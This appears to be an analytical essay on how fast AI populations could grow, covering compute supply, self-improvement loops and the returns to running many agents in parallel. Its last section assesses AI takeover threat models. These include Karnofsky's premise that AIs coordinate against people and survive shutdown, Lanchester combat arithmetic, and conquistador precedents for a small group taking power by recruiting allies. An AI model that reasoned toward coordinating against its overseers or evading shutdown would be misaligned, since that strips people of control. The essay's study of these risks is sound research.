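Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* makes a more modest forecast, in which each leading lab's effective workforce grows within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands, then hundreds of thousands. Anthropic's 30,000 agents in August 2026 already match the first step if each agent does as much work as an employee.

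### What companies plan to build

OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Its computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more per watt. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecasts put its capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from about threefold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

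In April 2026, Anthropic signed deals with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of compute, and Amazon aims to have one gigawatt of its own chips running for Anthropic this year. Anthropic also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Renting this capacity doesn't add to the world's total compute. xAI plans to expand Colossus 2, which Epoch AI lists as the world's largest AI data centre, to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026.

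Industry-wide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world economic output. Annual investment by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

### What could slow it down

Dean attributes the growth of compute to chips that do about 1.35 times as much arithmetic for their size each year and factories that make about 1.65 times as much chip area, for total growth of about 2.2-fold a year. Advanced packaging and the supply of fast memory limit production until 2027. In advanced packaging, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, joins processors to memory. The fast memory comes mainly from three companies. Memory now makes up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's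 *Our latest work*.

After 2027, Dean expects a shortage of silicon wafers. AI chips used at most 3 per cent of TSMC's most advanced production in 2023 and could use about 40 per cent by 2027. AI chip production could then no longer grow much by taking wafers from phones and laptops, and he thinks its growth would slow to about 1.25-fold a year. With chips still improving 1.35-fold a year, total compute would grow 1.7-fold a year and double every 16 months. At that rate, 7 million workers would take about 13 years to become 8 billion.

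Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI works out to 15 workers per H100-equivalent running GPT-5, so 8 billion workers would need about 530 million H100-equivalents, 27 times as many as manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts an Anthropic data centre in Indiana, with the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, at $35 billion and 1.1 gigawatts. At the same cost and power per H100-equivalent, 8 billion workers would need $27 trillion and 840 gigawatts, more than half of all US generating capacity. With the cheaper, more efficient chips that Dean expects by 2027, they would still need $8 trillion and about 290 gigawatts.

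That total is eight years of AI investment at the 2026 level, so reaching billions of workers in this decade would need large gains in software, much more spending, or both. Epoch AI doubts that spending can grow fast enough for long. Once the leading developers have taken over most of the world's chips, keeping up their fourfold growth would require AI investment to more than double every year. An industry that accounts for 1 per cent of the world's output and doubles every year would reach all of it in under seven years. Epoch therefore thinks such growth is possible only if AI speeds up the whole economy. Even if spending stayed flat, the number of chips would keep rising for several years, and each new generation would do more per dollar.

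Demand doesn't seem to limit growth. Google's token count and Exponential View's worldwide count have both grown about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI puts supply growth at 3.4-fold. Epoch also estimated how much AI the world's roughly 30 million software engineers could use. About 47 per cent of them use it daily. If they all used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce about 6 billion at the context lengths typical of coding. If the ratio of demand to supply rose almost threefold a year, demand would catch up in roughly five months to three years.

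Those are weak proxies, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens come from small, cheap models, and price changes have also affected demand. But hourly chip rental prices rose about 30 per cent in early 2026, and Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at busy times. Both suggest that the supply of chips, rather than demand, now limits how many AIs are running. Epoch expects companies facing a shortage to keep the largest models for work valuable enough to justify their price, such as coding, while most people use smaller ones.

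More compute per task works against all the other trends. A company that moved all its chips from Kimi K2.6 to a model like GPT-5.5, which probably takes nearly four times as much compute per token, would need almost a year of 4.6-fold annual growth to get back to its previous number of instances, though each would be more capable.

### Could growth feed on itself?

Karnofsky described two feedback loops that could drive an AI population explosion. AIs could earn money that buys more chips, and they could do research that makes AI more efficient. The research loop matters more for the largest forecasts because it doesn't depend on building new factories.

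*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that a feedback loop speeds up when the elasticities around it multiply to more than 1. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Suppose 1 per cent more research effort makes AI software 0.6 per cent more efficient, and 1 per cent more efficiency adds 0.5 per cent to research effort. The product is 0.3, so a 1 per cent gain leads to a further gain of 0.3 per cent, then 0.09 per cent, and the gains add up to 1.43 per cent. If the elasticities were 1.5 and 0.8, the product would be 1.2, and each round would add more than the one before.

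Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loops are currently too weak to sustain an acceleration by themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger. They also warn that AI could get better at the narrow benchmarks of AI research without getting better at most other paid work. The number of AIs able to do well on research tests could then soar while the number able to do an accountant's job grew slowly. In a post for METR (2026), two of the economists add that much of the confusion about "recursive self-improvement" comes from people using the term to mean very different things.

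The supply of chips limits the loop in which AIs earn money that buys more AIs. Anthropic's revenue rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it reportedly doubled its quarterly spending on compute from $3 billion to $6 billion the next quarter. So Anthropic's earnings do buy more AIs. But the world's supply of chips grew far more slowly than Anthropic's revenue, so much of such money must go to outbidding other buyers or paying higher prices.

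MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the research loop once AIs can replace human AI researchers. Progress would still fade if each generation found smaller savings than the last, for example doubling efficiency, then raising it by half, then by less. To sustain progress, each doubling of research effort must at least double software efficiency. Studies of several kinds of software suggest that this has usually happened, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating loop at about even. This doesn't conflict with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, which describes a time when people still do much of the research.

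The number of AIs may grow more slowly because companies also need chips for experiments. Dean forecasts that research AIs will use only 6 per cent of the leading company's compute in 2027 and experiments 35 per cent, because a larger number of AIs would have too few chips to test their ideas.

Heavy use of AI in research does not prove that a self-improvement loop has taken off. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. That rate can't last a year, which would mean growth of about 4,000-fold. This usage is an input to the loop, and is weak evidence of how much efficiency the loop produces. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that returns will shrink, because adding agents and compute to a problem brings more waste and repetition, and that progress will look closer to linear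 than exponential.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines the threshold for AI self-improvement using a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above one, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. The threshold doesn't correspond to any particular level of ability, and a company could cross it before anyone saw progress speed up. Rapid progress can also happen below it, for example when a company buys many more chips. To tell whether rapid progress comes from crossing the threshold, researchers would need to measure how much of each improvement carries over to the next model, how long a development cycle takes, and how quickly further progress gets harder.

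## Do a million copies do the work of a million people?

A million copies can do about as much as a million people if the work divides into separate jobs. A translation agency with a million documents could give one to each copy, and the copies would not need to coordinate. Doubling the number of copies would double the output until the documents ran out.

Research is different because a discovery only has to be made once, so two teams that design the same algorithm add only one new algorithm to the world. The economist Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the research into different useful tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results.

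### How much do extra researchers add?

Economists usually assume that progress depends on the number of researchers like this:

speed of progress = k × N^λ

Here N is the number of researchers working at once, k stands for everything else that affects the rate of progress, and λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5.

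Jones (1995) proposed the model behind this formula in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* because earlier models predicted that growth would speed up as research expanded, and the record of industrialised countries did not show this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter", since researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. For example, several firms may race to patent the same drug, and only one gets the patent.

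The table applies the formula to 7 million workers, the number Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's chips could match, and to 10,000 researchers, roughly the number of people Epoch guessed the leading AI companies employed in 2025. An effective worker is a researcher whose work never overlaps with anyone else's.

| λ | 10,000 researchers | 7 million copies | Speed-up from 10,000 to 7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
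| 1 | 10,000 | 7 million | 700-fold |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 136,000 | 136-fold |
| 0.5 | 100 | 2,600 | 26-fold |
| 0.4 | 40 | 550 | 14-fold |

The last column is the most useful because the speed-up only assumes that λ is constant above 10,000 researchers, while the middle columns assume that it is constant from one researcher to millions.

People lose output in the same way. At λ = 0.75, a million human researchers would count as only about 32,000 effective workers, so under this formula a copy contributes less than a person only if λ is lower for copies.

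Neither 0.75 nor 0.5 is a measurement, because past data mostly reveal only the ratio of λ to another quantity, β, which measures how much harder new ideas become to find as a field advances. When research effort and technology both grow steadily, this ratio equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the effort. If the number of researchers and the efficiency of their software both grow 10 per cent a year, the ratio is 1, which fits equally well whether λ and β are both 1 or both 0.5. But a sudden 700-fold jump in researchers would at first speed up progress 700-fold if λ is 1, and 26-fold if λ is 0.5.

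Even the ratio is uncertain. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) gives 0.825 for computer chess, the field with the best data. Its 90 per cent intervals are 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision and 0.2 to 3.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best way to use limited resources). *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, takes a ratio of 1.25 from such studies and combines it with an assumed λ of 0.4 for software research.

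Trammell thinks the formula overestimates progress when N is very large, because it sets no limit on its speed. His example is a factory that makes robots. However many engineers joined its staff today, the factory would not be twice as productive ten minutes later, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. If a project needs ten experiments in a row and each takes three days, it takes a month with a hundred copies or a million. Better tools can raise the limit, such as an accurate simulator of the factory that lets engineers test many changes at once.

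Cunningham and colleagues warn that a shortage of human labour could also hold back research if AI can help with only some parts of it, for instance because it lacks taste in choosing problems. If copies did nine-tenths of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would finish ten times as fast, however many copies there were.

### Experiments with teams of agents

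Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single AI agents with teams of agents on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested four types of team. In the first, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers together. In the second, a coordinator directed the agents. In the third, the agents discussed the task among themselves. The fourth combined a coordinator with discussion. The table gives the change in average score compared with a single agent.

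| Task | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all the tasks and types of team, teams scored 0.3 per cent lower than single agents. Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. But the game required steps in a fixed order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, though only the crafting agent's work was necessary.

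The teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as one agent to do equally well. They also tended to do worse than one agent on tasks where it succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. The bug-fixing and command-line scores come from only 20 problems per setup, so the smaller differences in those scores may be due to chance.

This experiment gave teams and single agents the same total budget and used at most four agents. It therefore tests whether dividing a fixed amount of compute among several agents helps, and gives little information about what happens when a company adds chips and runs more agents.

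Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a team with a larger budget, in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 gave parts of a question to agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. On the company's own research test, the team did 90 per cent better than Opus 4 alone. When asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team found the correct answers by dividing up the search, while the single agent failed.

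According to Anthropic, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a team uses about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On another web-search test, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from using more tokens, which would help explain why teams gained so little on average when Kim, Gu and colleagues held the budget fixed. Anthropic also found that agents duplicated work when their instructions were vague. When the lead agent asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one agent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis and two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic added that most programming is harder to divide up than web research.

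The largest experiment is *Agensh* (2026), in which up to 1,024 agents had six hours to reproduce pandoc, a program that converts documents from one format to another. The version written by one agent passed 34 per cent of the tests. With 128 agents the pass rate was 51 per cent, and with 1,024 it rose only to 55 per cent.

The time the agents took is closer to what λ measures. The 128 agents had passed 30 per cent of the tests by the half-hour check, 32 agents by the one-hour check, and eight agents by the 90-minute check. If those times were exact, 16 times as many agents worked three times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. Because the checks were half an hour apart, the true value could be as low as 0.25 or much higher. Rebuilding an existing program is also probably easier to divide up than research.

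A team's results can keep improving as it grows, even after it becomes less efficient. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. One reason token use can rise with team size is that more pairs of agents might need to talk. The number of pairs is N × (N − 1) / 2, which is 28 for eight agents and about 500,000 for a thousand. Using a coordinator or dividing the agents into small groups avoids most of those conversations, as it does in a company.

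Results on AI research are mixed. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel helped on three tasks out of four. On a programming-contest puzzle, it raised the average best score by 21 per cent, but only 1.2 per cent of improvement came in the second half of the budget. On a task to improve the training of a small language model, the extra agents gave no gain. *ResearchGym* (2026) tested whether one agent could work better by running several experiments at once. Agents spent their time fixing coordination problems and did worse than when they ran experiments one after another. In one trial, the agent launched three experiments, could not see their output, and scored zero.

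*AIRA_2* (2026) fits agents' scores with a formula that uses the logarithm of the number of agents. For large teams, each doubling adds a roughly fixed amount to the score, whereas under N^λ it multiplies output by a fixed factor. A population of millions would therefore gain far less from its size under the logarithmic formula. But the researchers chose a formula with diminishing returns before fitting it, so the fit is weak evidence that returns fall that fast.

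### When copies make the same mistakes

Organisations use many people partly so that they can catch each other's errors, which works best when the errors differ. If each voter gets a question wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong about 10 per cent of the time and a majority of 11 about 1 per cent. But if the voters share half of their errors, so that they all give the same wrong answer on 10 per cent of questions, a majority of 11 is wrong about 10 per cent of the time. A majority of a million is also wrong about 10 per cent of the time, hardly better than three independent voters.

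*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes, using two sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models and one from 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time in the smaller set, compared with 33 per cent expected from random guessing. In the larger set, where most questions had ten possible answers, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

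Some of the agreement may not be error, because some of the test's official answers are wrong. Models that choose the right answer to such a question would count as making the same mistake. However, these were mostly different models, and copies of one model probably have more blind spots in common because they share all their weights. Random variation in their answers and different contexts still make copies differ somewhat.

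Copies that share the same mistakes are also worse at checking each other's work. Kim, Garg and colleagues had models mark other models' answers. The markers gave less accurate models inflated scores because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. The effect was strongest for models from the marker's own company or family.

Small failures in checking add up over a long job. Suppose an agent has an even chance of making a mistake in each hour of an eight-hour job, and redoes the hour whenever a checker finds one. The agent gets the whole job right 47 per cent of the time if the checker misses one mistake in ten, and 7 per cent of the time if the checker misses four in ten.

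Trammell applies the point to research. Even if every instance of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, he writes, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed with each other. He regards the lack of variety among today's AIs as a severe limitation. But he expects developers will eventually be able to make teams of AIs more varied than teams of people, because an artificial network is much easier to change than a brain.

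### What copies can do that people cannot

A company can't copy its best engineer, but it can run as many copies of its best model as its chips allow. Suppose one engineer in a thousand does the work of ten ordinary ones. A million engineers chosen at random would then do about 1 per cent more work than a million ordinary ones. If the work could be divided into separate jobs, a million copies of one top engineer would do ten times as much as the ordinary ones.

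Copies can also share what they learn. In *ENPIRE* (2026), several agents each controlled a robot and tested ways of training it. Without human instruction, the agents copied and merged methods that had worked for others, and larger groups found a successful method much faster. But each agent needed its own robot, so adding copies without adding robots would not have helped.

AI researchers that share their findings can do worse than ones working alone if they all follow the same early success. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compares three ways of organising AI researchers on several tasks, including speeding up GPU programs. Researchers that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced programs 1.9 to 27.5 per cent faster (measured by running time) than researchers working alone, and 1.3 to 33.9 per cent faster than researchers that shared without roles. Because the second range has a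 higher maximum, sharing without roles must have produced slower programs than working alone in at least one case.

Another advantage of AI agents is that they can forget failed ideas and start again, which people can't do at will. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, teams of agents stopped making progress as their sessions grew longer, even when the agents could communicate. On one task, a team whose agents sometimes discarded their sessions finished 15 per cent ahead of agents that worked in parallel and never discarded theirs.

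Trammell expects replacing human researchers with AIs to bring a large one-time improvement in how well researchers can work in parallel. AI researchers can share context, code and records of experiments, and they won't leave to start a rival company. He thinks this could speed up research considerably, but argues that there would still be an upper limit, which a fast-growing population could reach.

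Copies also don't sleep or eat, as Hyperdimensional points out, but the estimate of 7 million workers already includes this advantage.

Speed is worth more than the same amount of extra headcount. If a company uses its chips to run a tenth as many copies at ten times the speed, the total work stays the same but fewer copies get in each other's way. With N workers' worth of output and each copy running s times as fast as a person, the effective number is

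s × (N / s)^λ = N^λ × s^(1 − λ)

Replacing 7 million human-speed workers with 700,000 copies that run ten times as fast raises the number of effective workers from about 136,000 to 242,000 at λ = 0.75, and from about 2,600 to 8,400 at λ = 0.5.

But running copies faster lowers their total output. In Dean's choice between 440,000 slow copies and 1,000 copies 30 times as fast, the fast copies do more research under the formula only if λ is below about 0.56. A faster AI researcher also still has to wait for its experiments.

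### Researchers and experiments need the same chips

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies are short of compute for experiments, not of researchers. A chip running a research AI can't also run an experiment. The article concludes that a company should run no copies of an AI whose ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers.

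The article quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme might go five times faster with ten times the compute, which implies that progress scales with compute to the power of about 0.7. The leading company in Dean's forecast uses 6 per cent of its compute to run research AIs and 35 per cent for experiments. Moving the AIs' share to experiments would give them 41 per cent and, by that guess, speed up progress by about 12 per cent. So the AIs are the better use of that compute only if they speed up progress by more than 12 per cent.

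That is a much lower bar than "run no copies" suggests. Copies can help without having brilliant ideas, for instance by finding a bug before it ruins an experiment or stopping a run that is clearly failing. They could also save a company money on salaries, which it could spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models.

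Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much inference research AIs use at the leading companies, though they cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to the final training of its models. Inference Magazine made a rough guess that training the next model takes three times as much compute as experiments. If the OpenAI estimate is closer to the truth, companies have far more experimental compute than the magazine assumed, and a given number of research AIs would use a smaller share of it.

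The disagreement is mostly about how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, a company can make up for a shortage of chips with more or better researchers. When σ is close to 0, more researchers are useless without more chips, and vice versa, like drivers and taxis. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their main model, compute and researchers easily replaced each other. When they accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, σ was about 0. They attributed some of the uncertainty to poor data on pay and compute. In a later paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

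Whether a million copies can do the work of a million people probably depends most on how much their research requires the largest experiments. If small tests can teach them what they need, the copies could stay busy using a modest share of the chips. But if ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, most of the copies would be waiting for a few enormous training runs.

In *AutoScientists* (2026), teams of up to nine agents beat a single agent on a task about the coronavirus spike protein, but nine was not the best number for every task. The paper recommends that users first work out how many experiments they can run at once, then use only enough agents to keep that compute busy. This advice assumes that experiments limit progress.

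## Would greater numbers win a contest for power?

A large AI population could do an enormous amount of work and still have no power of its own, because its owners would choose the work and keep the proceeds. In his 2022 Cold Takes post on defeat, Karnofsky argues that such a population could nevertheless overpower everyone else on Earth, meaning that it could kill people, enslave them or contain them by force. He leaves aside whether AIs would ever want to do this, and asks readers to suppose that for some reason they do. His argument has five premises:

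1. Companies build AIs that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can do from a computer.
2. The number of these AIs comes to rival the human population.
3. The AIs earn money and gain other resources, until their economy is at least as large as the human one.
4. They coordinate with each other against people.
5. They survive attempts to switch them off.

Nobody has yet built an AI with the full range of skills in the first premise. At Anthropic, Claude led about a quarter of research and development work by August 2026, but always under human supervision.

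The premise about population depends on growth, because Karnofsky's starting figure of about 300 million AIs is far below the number of human workers. The number of AIs could reach the billions through either his feedback loops or a few more years of growth in computing capacity at the recent rate, if the growth can last.

The premise about resources is weaker. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that AIs don't need wages to work, so the money they earn will probably go to their owners. Grace adds that AIs without legal rights would find it hard to trade or take part in politics on their own account. So far, the money has gone to the owners, as Grace predicts. Claude, for example, owns none of Anthropic's revenue.

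Karnofsky simply assumes that the AIs coordinate. He also uses this assumption to answer people who expect rival companies and governments, each with its own AIs, to keep one another in check. If AIs everywhere cooperate and have different goals from people, he says, only the total numbers and resources on each side matter, regardless of who owns which AIs. This answer works only if all the AIs would join in.

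On the last premise, he thinks a large population of AIs would probably find some way to make itself safe from shutdown.

He expects some warning signs before a takeover but doubts they would be enough to prevent one. He notes that in civil wars and revolutions, people go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance to act together and win. The comparison leaves out an advantage that the owners of AIs have over governments facing a revolt, which is the ability to switch their opponents off. Early warning signs are therefore much more useful if people can still shut the AIs down, and much less useful if the last premise is true.

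Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion follows only if greater numbers and resources tend to win.

### Numbers in battle

The best-known rule for how much numbers count in battle comes from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who worked it out during the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, explains how it works. Suppose R red soldiers fight G green ones, and every soldier can aim at any enemy and choose a new target as soon as one falls. Each red soldier puts r enemies out of action per hour, and each green soldier g. Then

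red losses per hour = g × G

green losses per hour = r × R

From these rates, r × R² and g × G² both fall at the same speed, 2 × r × g × R × G. The difference between them never changes, so the side that starts with the larger value will still have soldiers when the other side has none. This is Lanchester's square law:

strength = effectiveness × numbers²

Suppose 2,000 reds fight 1,000 greens, and each green is three times as effective as a red. The reds' strength is 2,000², or 4 million, and the greens' is 3 × 1,000², or 3 million. The reds win and have 1,000 soldiers left. But if the greens can fight the reds in two groups of 1,000, one after the other, they beat the first group with about 816 soldiers left and the second with about 577.

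The law holds only when all the soldiers on both sides can fight at once. In hand-to-hand fighting, a larger army's extra soldiers can't reach the enemy, so its strength rises in proportion to its numbers, not their square. The same linear rule applies when both sides fire blindly into an area where they know the enemy is, because a shell is less likely to hit someone if there are fewer people to hit.

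MacKay also describes a battle in which a small, far more effective force has targets everywhere, while most of the huge force it faces can't get into the fight. Suppose 100 soldiers, each 1,000 times as effective as an enemy, face 10,000. By the square law, the 10,000 have ten times the strength and win. In MacKay's version, about 67 of the 10,000 are left when the small force has lost half its soldiers. He cautions that the large side could still win the later stages, once the numbers are closer and the square law applies again.

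Other researchers have fitted real battles to a general formula in which a side's strength rises with its numbers raised to some power. The best-fitting power varies so much between battles that MacKay considers the formula of little use for predicting any one of them. He cites an analysis of a range of battles that implies a power of about 0.7. The table shows how many times as effective each member of the smaller side must be to match the larger side under each rule.

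| Odds against the smaller side | Square law | Linear law | Power of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 10 to 1 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 17 to 1 | 289 | 17 | 7 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 1 million | 1,000 | 126 |

Karnofsky's 300 million AIs would be outnumbered about 17 to 1 by the roughly five billion people of working age. Each AI would have to match 289 people under the square law, or seven under the rule with a power of 0.7. If AIs instead outnumbered people 17 to 1, each person would have to match that many AIs.

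The square law has a poor record in real battles. An early test on Iwo Jima found a reasonable match with American losses. But in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), which proposes a replacement, the law predicted the battle of Kursk worse than simply using the average would have. MacKay isn't surprised by such failures, because battles with good daily records tend to be strings of small engagements rather than the single continuous fight Lanchester imagined.

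Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, tested short battles, which should suit the law better. Her data covered 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944, mostly two or three days long. In her method, a result of 0 would support the square law and a result of 1 the linear law. She got −0.59, which, taken literally, means that troops become deadlier as their own side shrinks. An earlier study of battles between 1618 and 1905 had found values between −0.27 and −0.87. In Fain's data, the ratio of the two sides' numbers explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in the ratio of their losses, and it predicted the winner poorly. She concluded that losses depend on numbers, though not in any simple way, and that tactics matter a great deal.

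Kirkpatrick (2021), in *How Important are Superior Numbers?*, found a clearer pattern in the American Civil War by counting only the soldiers who effectively took part in the fighting. The ratio of losses was inversely proportional to the ratio of those numbers, so a side with twice as many soldiers in action lost half as many as its opponent. Total army size mattered less than the ability to get units into action. By the same standard, AIs translating contracts add nothing to their side's strength, however many there are.

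Wild chimpanzees also seem to judge numbers on the spot. In experiments described in *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, researchers played the recorded call of an unfamiliar male, and only parties with at least three adult males approached. Combined with mathematical models, such experiments suggest that chimpanzees enter a contest when they outnumber their rivals by about 1.5 to 1. Belonging to a large community doesn't help a small party when it meets a bigger party from a smaller community.

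### Small forces that took large states

In the sixteenth century, a few hundred Europeans at a time took control of states with millions of people. Kokotajlo's 2020 post for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, gives three examples. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, who commanded Portuguese forces in the Indian Ocean, usually had about a thousand European soldiers and was heavily outnumbered in most of his battles. He set out to seize the ports that controlled the region's trade and took several of the most important within a few years, although his attack on Aden in 1513 failed.

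Kokotajlo estimates that Cortés's first force was about a thousandth the size of Tenochtitlan's. For it to win alone under the square law, each Spaniard would have had to be worth a million Aztec warriors. But at the final assault in 1521, about 1,000 Spaniards fought beside 80,000 to 200,000 warriors from peoples who resented Aztec rule, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Spaniards made up about 1 per cent or less of their own army. The two armies may have been about the same size, so the case is mainly evidence that a small group can direct a large army of other people. Afterwards the Spaniards broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

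Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of the Europeans' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Europeans also had more experience with this sort of conquest. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports and building forts around Africa.

Some readers objected that European diseases were the main cause of the conquests, as Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* is often taken to show. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox arrived after Cortés had held and lost the capital, that it struck his allies too, and that the last battle was still hard fought. Disease doesn't explain the Portuguese victories. But he accepts that it helped the Spaniards by spreading chaos, and the Inca empire was also in the middle of a civil war when Pizarro came. He says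 he is not a historian and had not investigated the cases in detail. Another reader asked why such takeovers are so rare today, and suggested that a modern conqueror would have to expect punishment from other states. An AI population would face these modern conditions.

If these cases are a good guide, a small group that is good at finding allies can defeat a larger one. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might begin as a contest between groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that end up in charge. The danger would then depend less on the size of the AI population and more on how many people would help the AIs.

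### Did numbers make people powerful?

Karnofsky treats a large population as a source of power. In human history, a large population has also been a result of power, since most of the growth came after people had spread across the world and taken up farming.

Grace attributes human power to shared knowledge. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age who struggles all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an ordinary modern American who can buy drinks from across the oceans. Bob is more powerful because he can use what other people discovered and built, and can trade with millions of them. Barak and Edelman, two computer scientists, make a similar point about Newton and Archimedes in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he was born later and had more to build on, and there is no reason to think he was cleverer.

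More people make more discoveries to share. Kremer compared societies that had no contact with each other and found that the larger ones later progressed faster, which is evidence that population size caused some of the difference. The effect can take thousands of years, and it doesn't decide contests between societies that meet later. In 1901, the United Kingdom, with about 41 million people, ruled British India, which had about 294 million. By then Britain had industry, a navy and an army in India that was mostly Indian.

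These causes may work faster for AI. An AI can learn much of humanity's shared knowledge from text, and Grace's best guess is that AIs will be better than people at absorbing it and at coordinating. Her argument counts more against the idea that a single clever machine would take over than against Karnofsky's idea. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. One AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann would not have cut that to a few hours. A hundred thousand such AIs might have cut it considerably, at least on paper, which is why Karnofsky counts them.

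Grace also expects most AI work to add to shared knowledge. Companies sell what their AIs produce, as households sell their labour, and she sees no more reason for AIs than for households to build up a private stock of inventions. If everyone can buy the AIs' inventions, those inventions make the buyers stronger too.

### Who owns the hardware

Chimpanzees never controlled anything that the human population needed in order to grow. Early humans got their food from land, plants and animals that chimpanzees did not own, and chimpanzees could not have stopped them from farming. The AI population, by contrast, runs entirely on machines that people own and electricity that people supply.

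The five leading developers used about 6 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and they rent many of the data centres they use. A 2025 Epoch AI survey of AI supercomputers covered an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. About three-quarters of the surveyed computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. Private companies owned about 80 per cent of the surveyed total.

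AI hardware is also more concentrated than a human population. Twenty-nine sites the size of Anthropic's Indiana data centre could hold every AI chip sold by the end of 2025. Companies spread their chips over many more sites, but a government could find the largest ones. The chips running at the start of 2026 needed only about 0.3 per cent of the world's average electricity generation. People could cut off that electricity without cutting off their own, and most of them lived without these machines five years ago.

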